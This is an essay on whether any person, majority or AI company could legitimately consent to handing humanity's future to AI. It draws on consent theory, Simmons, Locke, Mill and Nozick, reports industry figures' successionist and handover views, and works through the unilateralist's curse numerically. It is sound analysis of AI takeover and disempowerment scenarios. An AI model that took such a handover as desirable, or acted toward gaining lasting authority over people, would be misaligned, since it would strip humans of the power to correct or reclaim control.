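# Consent and legitimacy in a decision to hand the future to AI

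## What is being handed over, and what consent and legitimacy mean

Many people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence expect AI systems to become better than humans at running human affairs. Some of them think humanity should then let the systems do so permanently. A smaller number would accept a future in which AI systems continue to exist and humans do not. Whether any of these futures would be good is a separate question from who, if anyone, would have the right to choose one for everyone else. The second question belongs to an old part of political philosophy that deals with consent and the right to rule.

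The question became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described "handoverism", the view that humanity should live on but entrust its direction to AI, as alarmingly common among AI developers in San Francisco, and she could not see what part the consent of most of humanity played in it. Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that people inside the AI company Anthropic commonly favoured surrendering some decisions to superintelligent systems (systems far beyond human ability), and that executives at rival companies objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding any such view. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quoted him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination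 at the altar of efficiency or security". The denial did not persuade Williams (2026), who wrote *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that nobody had a less dangerous plan, short of not building superintelligent AI. By then, Marshall (2026) had brought the argument to general readers in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion piece in TIME.

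### Delegation, handover and replacement

Part of the dispute was about wording. Amodei complained that the reporting blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that carries out one task from beginning to end. Mowshowitz made the same point more bluntly, saying that of course AI gets some decision-making power, since his own coding assistant was using some as he wrote.

Delegation means letting AI make decisions under authority that people can take back. In a self-driving car, for example, the software picks the lane and the speed, the passenger picks the destination, and a legislature can order the whole fleet off the road. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. Whoever has control must also be able to reset the goals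 along the way. Control in this sense comes in levels. The passenger gives up control of the steering but keeps it at a higher level, over whether and where to travel. On this account, who can change the higher goals matters more than how many decisions machines make. An AI that designed every new drug would still be working by delegation if a health ministry could tell it to stop and could manage without it afterwards.

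The last condition is easy to lose. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People might then keep every legal power to switch the systems off but not know how to manage without them. In this way, delegation can turn into something more permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

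A handover gives AI systems lasting authority over humanity's direction, whether or not humans survive. In the version most people argue about, humans do survive. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who describes several forms of handover and, on her reading, prefers the one he calls "God". In this form, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (that it has the aims they would want it to have), and then tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". People in such a world need not suffer and might be very comfortable. But if they later wished they had kept the authority to decide, they could get it back only if the AI let them.

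Replacement is a handover after which no human beings exist and AI systems continue in their place. Successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity even if human beings die out, seems to have few open adherents. Teslo gives the example of Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then makes way for the main one. Replacement could also happen without killing, if a last generation had no children and left its machines running.

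### What people would lose

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) is about AI systems seizing power rather than people giving it to them, but its account of what humans would lose applies to both. Bales starts with two notions of power. Power over others is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to achieve one's ends is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a flourishing life.

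Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who fills which position, but does so with their consent and for their good. He calls power over others domination only when it is illegitimate. He calls it incapacitation when a person loses the power to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful work. He adds disenfranchisement, which happens to humanity as a whole when no human-centred process influences the decisions that shape civilisation. The process need not be democratic, and a dictator's whims would still count as human influence.

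People can delegate without losing any of this, and delegating may well add to what they can do. Bales points out that one party can gain power to achieve things without another losing any. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and leaves other people healthier. For the same reason, it is hard to judge a handover by living standards. People under a benevolent AI might be healthier, richer and freer in their daily lives than anyone before them and still be completely disenfranchised.

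Whether they would also be dominated depends on whether the AI's power over them was legitimate. Legitimacy is also what distinguishes the coach's power from a kidnapper's. Even an AI that behaved well might dominate them. On a view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, having the ability to control people illegitimately amounts to domination, even without ever using it.

Under replacement, humans would hand over everything, except that they might leave behind a plan for AI systems to carry out in their absence. Bales allows that humanity would then, in a sense, still be directing civilisation. The generation that wrote the plan would have enormous influence, but no later human would have any.

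### Consent, waiver and authorization

Consent is a person's informed, voluntary and competent permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. *Consent* (Dougherty 2021) describes it as releasing other people from duties. A surgeon who operates on a patient's knee with her permission is treating her, but operating without it may be battery under medical law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes. A successful operation is no defence. Consent releases others only from duties owed to the person who gives it, so one patient cannot consent on behalf of another.

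Saying yes has this effect only under certain conditions. One is competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* ties competence to the particular decision, so a person may be competent to sell a house but not to choose between two medical treatments. It is not obvious who would count as competent to judge a permanent transfer of authority to minds more capable than any human's.

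*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent requires a person to understand what she is authorizing, as well as to be competent and choose freely. This is a serious obstacle at present, because people can hardly give informed consent to a handover that has only been described in outline. Teslo had trouble finding any concrete account of what one would look like in practice.

Consent must also be voluntary. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, takes this to exclude coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. It requires a real alternative too, which could count as part of voluntariness but deserves separate attention here. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, describes an everyday failure of consent in which people click "agree" on software terms that they cannot negotiate and do not understand. A developer at a large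 AI company told Teslo that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option after it. If he is right, even worldwide agreement would carry little weight as consent, because people would be agreeing to what was going to happen anyway.

Consent can be valid even when the alternative is bad. A patient who agrees to an operation because they would die without it still gives valid consent. But a party that creates a danger and then asks for authority to deal with it has a weaker claim to valid consent than a surgeon, who did not cause the disease.

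Waiver and authorization are both related to consent, and both matter for a handover. People who waive a claim give it up, so others no longer owe them what it protected. Singh mentions parties to a contract who waive a jury trial by accepting arbitration. Authorization goes further and gives someone else the power to make decisions that bind the person who grants it. A waiver alone does not give anyone that power. For example, someone who waives her say in where the family goes on holiday has not promised to go with them. A handover would seem to need both, because people would have to give up their claim to a say in humanity's direction and give AI systems a right to decide it for them.

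The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out two classic models of how people authorize a ruler. For Thomas Hobbes, a covenant creates the sovereign's authority, and no further question of legitimacy arises as long as the sovereign protects its subjects. Alexander's "God" is close to this model. But Hobbes also held that nobody can give up the right to self-preservation, so a replacement that involved killing would fall outside any authority he recognised.

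John Locke held that individuals have political authority before there is a state and transfer it by consent. A ruler who oversteps natural law loses that authority. Locke's model seems stricter for a handover to AI, because people can transfer only the authority they have, and it is hard to see how one person could hold her neighbour's or grandchild's share. Locke also weakened his own test by counting mere residence in a country as tacit consent. Singh reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent meaningless, because people who never agreed are governed just like those who did.

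### A good decision and the right to make it

Suppose a stranger gets into your bank account and, without asking, moves your savings from a poor fund to a good one. Five years later you have a third more than you would have had. The stranger chose well, perhaps better than you would have, but he had no right to make the choice. He cannot charge you for it or object when you move the money back. By contrast, an adviser you hired who then lost some of your money had the right to decide but decided badly.

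Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes between justifying a state and establishing its legitimacy. To justify a state is to answer objections to having it by showing that it is morally acceptable and preferable to the alternatives without a state. A state's legitimacy is its right to impose binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. Simmons compares the state to a business, which may be efficient, generous and good to have around without having a right to you as a client. Providing benefits that nobody asked for does not create such a right either. In the Lockean tradition, which Simmons defends, a state's right to rule has to come from its actual history with each of its subjects, and free, informed consent is the kind of event that could create that right. A state may therefore be legitimate toward some of the people it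 rules but not others.

For AI, this means proof that it would govern better, with fewer wars and longer lives, for example, would help justify its rule but would not establish its right to rule. The merits can still affect legitimacy. Simmons reads Locke as holding that people cannot bind themselves to an immoral arrangement, so a sufficiently bad handover would lack legitimacy even if everyone had consented to it.

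Not everyone accepts such a sharp division. Immanuel Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure outside a state, so everyone has a duty to join one, whether or not they agree. Someone who believed that only AI rule could prevent a catastrophe might reason the same way. Simmons replies that Kant never explains how a person who respects other people's rights but declines to join injures anyone. That reply seems fair when the person who declines is harmless, but weaker when safety depends on everyone taking part.

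An objection going back to David Hume is that nearly all states began in violence, and hardly anyone was asked to consent. A test of actual consent would therefore count against most human governments as well as against AI, which is a real problem for Simmons's position. But a reader who drops the consent test for this reason can still distinguish between having the right to govern and governing well. Someone who thinks that fair elections confer that right, for example, can still ask whether the winners govern well.

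### Moral right and public acceptance

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in a different sense, taken from the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in its authority. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses this sense to distinguish legitimacy from alignment. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a legitimacy crisis if the public did not recognise its power as rightful. As evidence, he cites social media platforms, which gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules.

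Acceptance of this kind matters in practice because people resist power they think nobody authorized, but it cannot replace the moral right. Simmons objects that if belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. He adds that people have often come to feel bound to whoever held irresistible power over them. An AI system able to change minds on a large scale would make the objection more pressing, because it could produce the belief that was supposed to authorize it. It is therefore best to use "legitimacy" for the moral right and "acceptance" for the belief.

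Several parties might hold the right to hand the future to AI. The individual is the natural place to start, because consent is clearest when a person decides about her own life, though even there most legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let oneself be killed. The companies that develop AI may be able to bring about a handover whether or not they have the right to. The AI systems' own claim would rest on better judgement. A democratic majority has a more familiar claim, but someone must first settle who belongs to the electorate. People not yet born cannot vote, so a proxy would have to speak for them. A handover might also be based on hypothetical consent, which is the agreement people would give under fair conditions but have not given, but Simmons does not accept this as a substitute for actual consent.

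## What one person can consent to

The unanimity argument against any handover is that each living person holds claims that a handover would set back, and only that person can waive them. Some people will refuse, so a handover would wrong them however many others agree. If this argument works, it rules out a handover by world referendum as firmly as one by a single company.

### What each person stands to lose

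A person might lose her life, her self-government or her share in the common future. A replacement that involved killing would take all three. A handover that people survived might leave them safe and comfortable but would end their say in humanity's future. Taking away one person's say can still wrong her even though it is tiny, about one part in eight billion even if power were shared equally. An official who strikes one voter off the roll wrongs her, although her vote would almost certainly not have changed the result.

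It is harder to find a loss in a painless handover that takes effect after everyone's natural death. Suppose people arrange for an AI to take charge the day after the last person now alive has died. It would not kill or rule any of them. It would rule any younger humans alive by then, who have claims of their own. If there were none because people alive today had been forced not to have children, that would set back a very weighty claim of theirs, but they would lose no such claim if they had chosen not to have any.

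That leaves the share in the common future, which people may wish for without having a claim to it. People plant orchards and keep up languages partly for those who come after them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who encourages another person to build plans on his conduct takes on obligations to that person, which can be outweighed but not ignored. But Mill was thinking of contracts and marriages, and nobody promised the people who plant orchards that anyone would be there to benefit, so the claim looks weak on this basis.

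When a handover becomes irrevocable matters more than when the AI takes over. If the arrangement becomes irrevocable today, people lose the power to change course today, even if the AI takes over only in a century. If people alive now could cancel it at any time until the last of them died, it would leave their claims almost untouched. Nearly any other handover would set back something that living people have a claim to.

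### Giving up one's own freedom

One person's consent cannot release anyone from duties owed to somebody else. Mill likewise thought that a person should be free to run his own life, but not to do as he pleases with someone else's on the pretext that it is his own business. The unanimity argument relies only on this point. Whether a person can permanently give up her own self-government is more doubtful. If nobody can validly do this, even the consent of all eight billion people would not be enough to legitimize a handover.

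Locke thought people could not consent to another's absolute, arbitrary power, because they have no such power over their own lives to give away. He believed human lives belong to God, so readers who do not share his theology need another reason to accept his conclusion. As Ellerman points out in *Inalienable Rights*, Locke did allow people to sell themselves into service if the master's power had limits, which Locke called "drudgery". By that test, people could perhaps consent to the rule of an AI that was bound never to kill or injure them. But Locke's example was a biblical law that freed a servant whose master knocked out his eye or tooth, and presumably someone other than the master could enforce that law, whereas after a handover only the AI could enforce the limits on its own power.

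Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery rests on liberty rather than God. He argued that we should leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up his liberty by that one choice. After that, his staying is no evidence that he wants to stay. The principle of freedom therefore cannot require that he be "free not to be free". The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* finds this unclear, since people trade away some freedom in nearly every contract and Mill accepted that. On its reading, slavery differs because the slave gives up freedom completely and permanently. People under a benevolent AI might keep a great deal of daily freedom, so a handover need not take their freedom away completely. It would still be permanent, and Mill doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should be irrevocable.

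The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took the opposite view. He considered whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery and wrote, "I believe that it would." Frederick (2014) notes in *Voluntary Slavery* that Nozick gave no argument for this but that others have. Hillel Steiner argues that people can waive the right to own themselves like any other right, and that doing so might sometimes serve their ends best. Walter Block and Stephen Kershnar defend voluntary slavery as a lesser evil, for example when a parent sells himself to buy food or medical treatment for his family. This last defence carries over to AI most easily, because someone could reasonably prefer a cure for her child to a say in how the world is run.

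History gives some reason for caution about such bargains. Ellerman reports that an 1859 Louisiana law let free people of colour choose a master and become slaves for life. Probably few of those who signed did so because they liked the terms.

Ellerman's own objection is that the slavery contract is impossible to carry out, whether or not the person agreed under pressure or had only bad alternatives. He builds on the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson's observation that people can transfer their goods but not their judgement. The slave still thinks, decides and is responsible for what he does, but the law treats his obedience as though it made him a thing. Ellerman accepts that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary employment, which most readers will think goes too far. The argument also fits a handover to AI rather badly, because people can transfer control of armies, budgets and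 power stations to a machine even though they cannot transfer their conscience.

Even if Nozick is right that a person may sell himself into slavery, he may not sell anyone else. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius argued that if one person may enslave himself, "a whole people" may transfer its sovereign rights for the sake of better government. But a people consists of separate persons, some of whom will not have agreed. So even the most permissive view of waiver would let an AI rule only those who volunteered, while a handover would cover everyone.

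### Changing one's mind

Suppose everyone did agree to hand the future to AI, and ten years later a woman who signed the agreement wants a say again. It is not obvious that her signature still binds her.

Consent can be valid even when its result cannot be undone. A patient can consent to an amputation, for example, but the surgeon's authority over her ends with the operation. In a handover, a person could not take the authority back, and the AI would keep using it over her even after she objected. *Weak Paternalism* similarly argues that to enforce a slavery contract, the state has to use force against someone who is no longer willing. That is harm to another person, which Mill thought the law could prevent. The paper would still have the state enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal frequently and limited what the master could demand.

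Frederick reaches a similar position for a different reason. People learn what kind of life suits them by trying it, and their expectations are often wrong, so he rejects lifelong slavery contracts but would enforce fixed terms of up to about five years. He also compares some willing slaves to a person who enters a detoxification programme knowing that the staff will ignore her pleas to leave. Ignoring her pleas seems acceptable largely because the programme ends, and she can then judge whether it was worth it.

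D. H. Regan makes a more radical argument, which draws on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. He treats the motorcyclist who rides without a helmet and the injured, wiser motorcyclist of a year later as different people, so the first harms the second. If that were right, nobody could waive a claim on behalf of her later self. *Weak Paternalism* replies that a rider who dies instantly leaves no later self to harm, so Regan's argument would justify preventing the lesser injury but not the fatal one. It would fail in the same way for AI, because it would count against a comfortable handover that people lived to regret but not against a replacement in which willing people all died at once.

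A simpler view is that she is the same woman and has changed her mind. Her earlier agreement still matters, because other people may have made plans around it. Mill thought such obligations should have little effect on a person's legal freedom to leave, but a great effect on whether she ought to. If he was right, her consent is a delegation, which gives the AI authority over her only while she continues to agree. Consent to anything more lasting would depend on Nozick's view or one close to it.

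### A veto for everyone

Among eight billion people, someone is bound to refuse, and children and some others can't properly be asked. But Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone's actual consent were required, you could stop me driving in your town and I could stop you heating your house with coal. We would all block one another in a "society of stalemates". If the unanimity argument forbids a handover only because it forbids nearly everything, it gives no reason to object to AI in particular.

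Hansson's solution starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. A greater total benefit is not enough, because the benefit might all go to someone else. Requiring each separate risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since that would end road traffic. He would let people expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of shared risk-taking from which she herself benefits. For example, drivers accept the risk from each other's cars so that they can all drive.

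A defender of AI rule could claim to meet this condition, since everyone would give up the same share of control and gain in health and safety. As far as risk goes, this is a reasonable answer if the AI turns out as promised. But Hansson also notes that bad luck evens out only over many decisions, and that no number of decisions could even out a nuclear war. The same would be true of a failed handover.

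The answer also applies only to risk. A driver who endangers me does not gain the right to decide where I go. In a handover, people's loss of authority would be certain and intended, so it could not be dismissed as a small risk.

A low probability of harm may not make a risk acceptable, even where the harm really is a matter of chance. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who puts one bullet in one of a huge number of revolvers, picks one at random and fires it at a sleeping neighbour. With enough revolvers, this puts the neighbour in less danger than the man's toaster does, since the toaster could start a fire. Yet he is allowed to make toast but not to do this. Smith argues that a death from the toaster fire would need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, whereas the shooting would not, because the bullet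 had to be in one of the revolvers. He suggests that we have a right against risks like the revolver, however improbable the harm. As long as nobody can reliably check what an AI aims at, giving it unlimited authority looks more like firing the revolver than making toast, because it is not clear that its turning on the people under it would need a special explanation.

Some irreversible acts that affect everyone don't need everyone's consent. Health workers eradicated smallpox without asking every person on Earth, and they wronged nobody, because nobody had a claim to keep the disease. But a handover to AI would take away something people do have a claim to. They would also lose the means of getting it back, unlike someone who loses a vote about a new road and can try again next year.

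### One refuser among eight billion

Suppose everyone who can be asked has agreed to a handover with full understanding, except one beekeeper in Slovenia. She is competent, has heard the case for it, and says no. Suppose also that the AI cannot govern the others and leave her alone, since much of the problem would disappear if it could.

When one person refuses, everyone else's consent releases the AI only from what it would owe them. It doesn't give the AI her permission, even though many people will find it absurd that she could stop everyone else. The number of people who consent affects how much is at stake, but not whether she has consented.

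The stakes can still matter. Frederick discusses a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor, and he agrees with most philosophers that the surgeon may not do it. He also reports general, though not universal, agreement that it would be permissible to kill one person to save a million or a billion. If even a life can be outweighed, so can a share in humanity's direction. If the handover were the only way to stop a plague that would kill a billion people, the beekeeper's veto would surely have to give way. If the handover would only make everyone else happier, whether the veto should stand depends on what rights are. Smith assumes that no amount of pleasure could justify infringing a right, while on other views a right is one of many considerations to be weighed.

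This exposes a gap in the unanimity argument, which assumes that setting back a person's claim wrongs her. Smith describes David McCarthy's case of a man who suddenly falls ill and takes someone else's medicine because there is no time to ask. He infringes the owner's right but does nothing impermissible. Hansson similarly says that a person's right against risk need only be overridden, not cancelled. The unanimity argument therefore shows that a handover would infringe the beekeeper's claim, and that anyone who goes ahead needs a reason strong enough to override it. It does not show that such a reason is impossible.

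Having a strong enough reason would not make the AI the beekeeper's rightful ruler. Simmons allows that a state can be legitimate toward some of its subjects and not others, and the AI would not be legitimate toward her. Locke went further in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), holding that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power without consent puts himself in a state of war with that person. He reasoned that someone who did this would probably destroy the other person whenever he felt like it. A truly benevolent AI would be less likely to do that, but the beekeeper would have to take other people's word that it was benevolent.

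In practice, others would refuse too. If only 5 percent of people did, that would be about 400 million people, and a reason good enough to override one person's claim might not be good enough to override theirs.

An emergency also justifies only what it requires. The sick man may take only the dose he needs. A plague could justify giving an AI sweeping powers until the plague was over, but that would be a drastic form of delegation rather than a handover. A danger could justify a handover only if nothing short of permanent authority could contain it. Someone who believes that only a permanent AI ruler could hold back other, more dangerous AI systems thinks we face such a danger, and would have to show that we do before overriding even one person's refusal.

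## A few developers deciding for everyone

One AI company might be able to bring about a handover to AI, or make one very hard to avoid, without asking anyone outside the company. The developer who saw no alternative to AI rule was helping to build the technology, yet Teslo remarked that he sounded as though someone else had already settled the matter.

Some people in his position have said publicly what they want. For others, the public has only the claims of critics and rivals, several of whom run competing businesses.

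### What successionists have said

The most famous successionist remark is second-hand. According to Sigal Samuel in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two argue at a party, gave a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark says Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people left it free. Page does not seem to have defended the view in print.

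The charge of speciesism is about whose interests count. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word famous, wanted people to give animals' suffering equal weight, but he did not propose that animals should govern. Even if Page was right that preferring humans is a prejudice, that would not entitle him to act on this belief for everyone else.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that digital minds or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He said that no government or organization gives humanity a single view of how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton treats the lack of anyone who can decide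 for humanity as a reason to expect succession, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could authorize it.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. He compared humanity to someone carrying the torch of consciousness and suggested that AI could carry it much further. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella joked that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. His remark illustrates the consent problem, since by his own guess most people in the room held a view that most people elsewhere don't share.

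Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Their attendance doesn't show that they agreed, and Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. But an unnamed researcher from a major AI company told her he would accept humans not surviving, because AI trained on human writing would in some sense carry on the human spirit. He cannot accept that outcome on her behalf.

Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he described superintelligence spreading to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo takes this to mean that Musk accepts human extinction, but he could have meant only that humanity would have achieved something remarkable. Mills reports that Musk also expects people to become "like pet Labradors" and has backed brain implants to help them keep up with AI.

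Nobody seems to have counted how many people in the industry hold such views. Samuel thinks successionism is becoming highly influential. Teslo thinks it is uncommon, although she has overheard people say that humanity could disappear if something better took its place.

### What the companies say

Resignation seems to be more common than enthusiasm. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) discusses how people could keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable. Dean Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but he wrote that the views were his own. The essay came out of a Harvard lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball told the audience that the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people agreed that this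 was inevitable, but not necessarily that it was good. He said he despised this consensus. He also thought its adherents had overestimated how fast AI would displace people, since far fewer had lost their jobs than those adherents would have predicted five or ten years earlier.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control, in *People must remain in control of the future*, as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they thought every leading company should be willing to say the same. They added that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond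 their understanding.

This clearly rejects handover. But as Faisal describes the proposal, the companies would agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, and that limit could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. The companies would still be making a very large decision for everyone else.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Mills relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions for what its employees think, and on public remarks for what Amodei thinks. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. Mills also cites an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic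 replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

A hospital that turns life-critical cases over to AI is delegating as long as it can go back to using doctors. The economy Amodei imagined is closer to a handover, but he offered it as one possibility, not a recommendation.

Castro reports that Amodei compared AI rule to autocracy in his denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks support for handover is still a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks before her essay appeared, so her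 estimate is an impression, not a survey result. Mowshowitz, who dislikes the companies' plans, found the denial consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of. He notes that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus.

On this evidence, Amodei favours delegating a great deal to AI, but the claim that he wants a handover is an inference. His opinion would not settle who has the right to decide, though. He would have no right to impose a handover even if he wanted one, and as long as he doesn't, everyone else still depends on him and his successors at the company not to change their minds.

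### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer sincerely wanted what is best for everyone, and would go ahead with a handover only after concluding that it would do more good than harm, this would be a weak safeguard. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if any one member of a group can act alone, and each follows their own judgement, the group will act too often.

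Suppose the handover has a true value of −1, on a scale where zero means it makes the world neither better nor worse. Each developer estimates this value with a random error that is normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A developer goes ahead if the estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. A single developer therefore has a probability of 0.16, or about one in six, of wrongly going ahead.

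Now suppose five developers make their estimates independently, and each correctly holds back with probability 0.84. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 0.42, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 0.58. With ten developers it is 0.82. The risk rises even though each developer is as careful as before, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Among ten developers, the highest estimate will on average be about +0.5 for an act that is really worth −1. Similarly, the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

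Requiring everyone to agree produces the opposite error. Suppose the act is good, with a true value of +1. Each developer has an 84 percent chance of recognizing that it is good, but the chance that all five do is only 42 percent. A unanimity rule would therefore block the act 58 percent of the time with five developers and 82 percent of the time with ten. The table gives the chances of both errors for five developers under three rules.

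| Rule for five developers | Chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an act worth +1 is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority must approve | 3% | 3% |
| All must approve | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity. People in this position who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts or blocks too often. They suggest several ways to do this. The members could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. A member who cannot talk to the others could allow for the fact that being the only one in favour is a sign of having overestimated the value of acting. Or members could defer to what the group would decide, for example by majority vote, even when confident the group is wrong.

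AI developers do not fit the model exactly. They read the same papers and hire from one another, so their errors are probably correlated. If they all made the same error, any of ten developers would be no more likely to act than a single one, but consulting each other would not help either. They may also share a bias, since people who fear a technology are less likely to spend their careers building it. If each developer's estimates were half a point too high on average, a single developer would go ahead with the bad act 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84 percent of the time. The model also leaves out money and ambition, which probably make a bad decision more likely.

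If five companies voted among themselves, they would be less likely to make a terrible decision than if each acted alone, but people outside those companies would have no more say than before. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) states the principle that neither one company nor an oligopoly should determine the basic architecture of society. Ball also wrote that no single company, industry or even society could answer these questions alone.

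### Innovators never ask permission

A developer might object that nobody held a referendum on the printing press, the railway or the web. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that someone who wins a fair competition does the losers no wrong, even though they suffer from losing. If inventors needed the consent of everyone whose life they might change, they could hardly invent anything.

This is a good reply to some of the companies' critics. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses the companies of unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) objects that no one voted to build AI that can replace human labour, and that a truly democratic process would start by asking whether to build it. But the power loom also replaced human labour, and no one voted for it either.

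But people can still respond to ordinary inventions. Legislatures regulated the railways after they arrived, and could have closed them. A handover would take away that power, so past inventions are no precedent for it. The danger of the technology matters too. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. Most people would not accept that as ordinary business.

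The difficult case is a company that builds superintelligence but leaves the handover for later. If people could keep control of such a system, building it would be a very risky innovation, and the usual arguments about risk would apply. But the developer Teslo met believed that once superintelligence existed, humanity would have no option but to hand over control. Someone who believes this can't also say that he is only inventing something and leaving the decision to society, because by his own account building it makes that decision.

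### Holding back also imposes a future

A company that could hand control to a sufficiently capable AI but refuses is also deciding for people who never agreed to it. Some 60 million people die each year, and such an AI might save many of them. Mills attributes a version of this argument to Amodei and others, who think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters.

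The argument does show that delay needs a defence. A cure in ten years is no use to someone who is dying now, and she might reasonably resent being told that waiting keeps humanity's options open.

The benefits of AI are a weaker argument for a handover than for delegation, which people can revoke. Mills reports that proponents use self-driving cars as their example, but using a self-driving car is delegation, and an AI could cure diseases and warn of floods on the same terms. To justify a handover by its benefits, a developer would have to show that those benefits depend on giving the AI authority that nobody can take back.

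A company that holds back does not rule anyone either. It may be failing to help people, which can be a serious wrong, but it leaves them and their governments free to decide differently later. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI, however, would bind people who wanted the technology, so whoever imposed it would need the right to do so, just as someone imposing a handover would.

### A rival would do it anyway

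If a less careful company is about to put its own AI in charge, a careful one might think it should do so first. Companies use this defence most often for building dangerous AI at all, but it also applies to a handover.

The factual claim has some support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who don't, so people could lose control without anyone choosing it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle but says that organisations end up bringing it closer whatever their original goal.

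The unilateralist's curse supports the claim too. With ten independent developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the bad act is 82 percent. If one of them resolves never to act, the chance falls only to 79 percent. If all ten agree to act only when at least six are in favour, it falls to about 0.2 percent. An agreement among all of them therefore reduces the risk far more than one developer's restraint does, which gives anyone who sincerely relies on this defence a strong reason to seek one.

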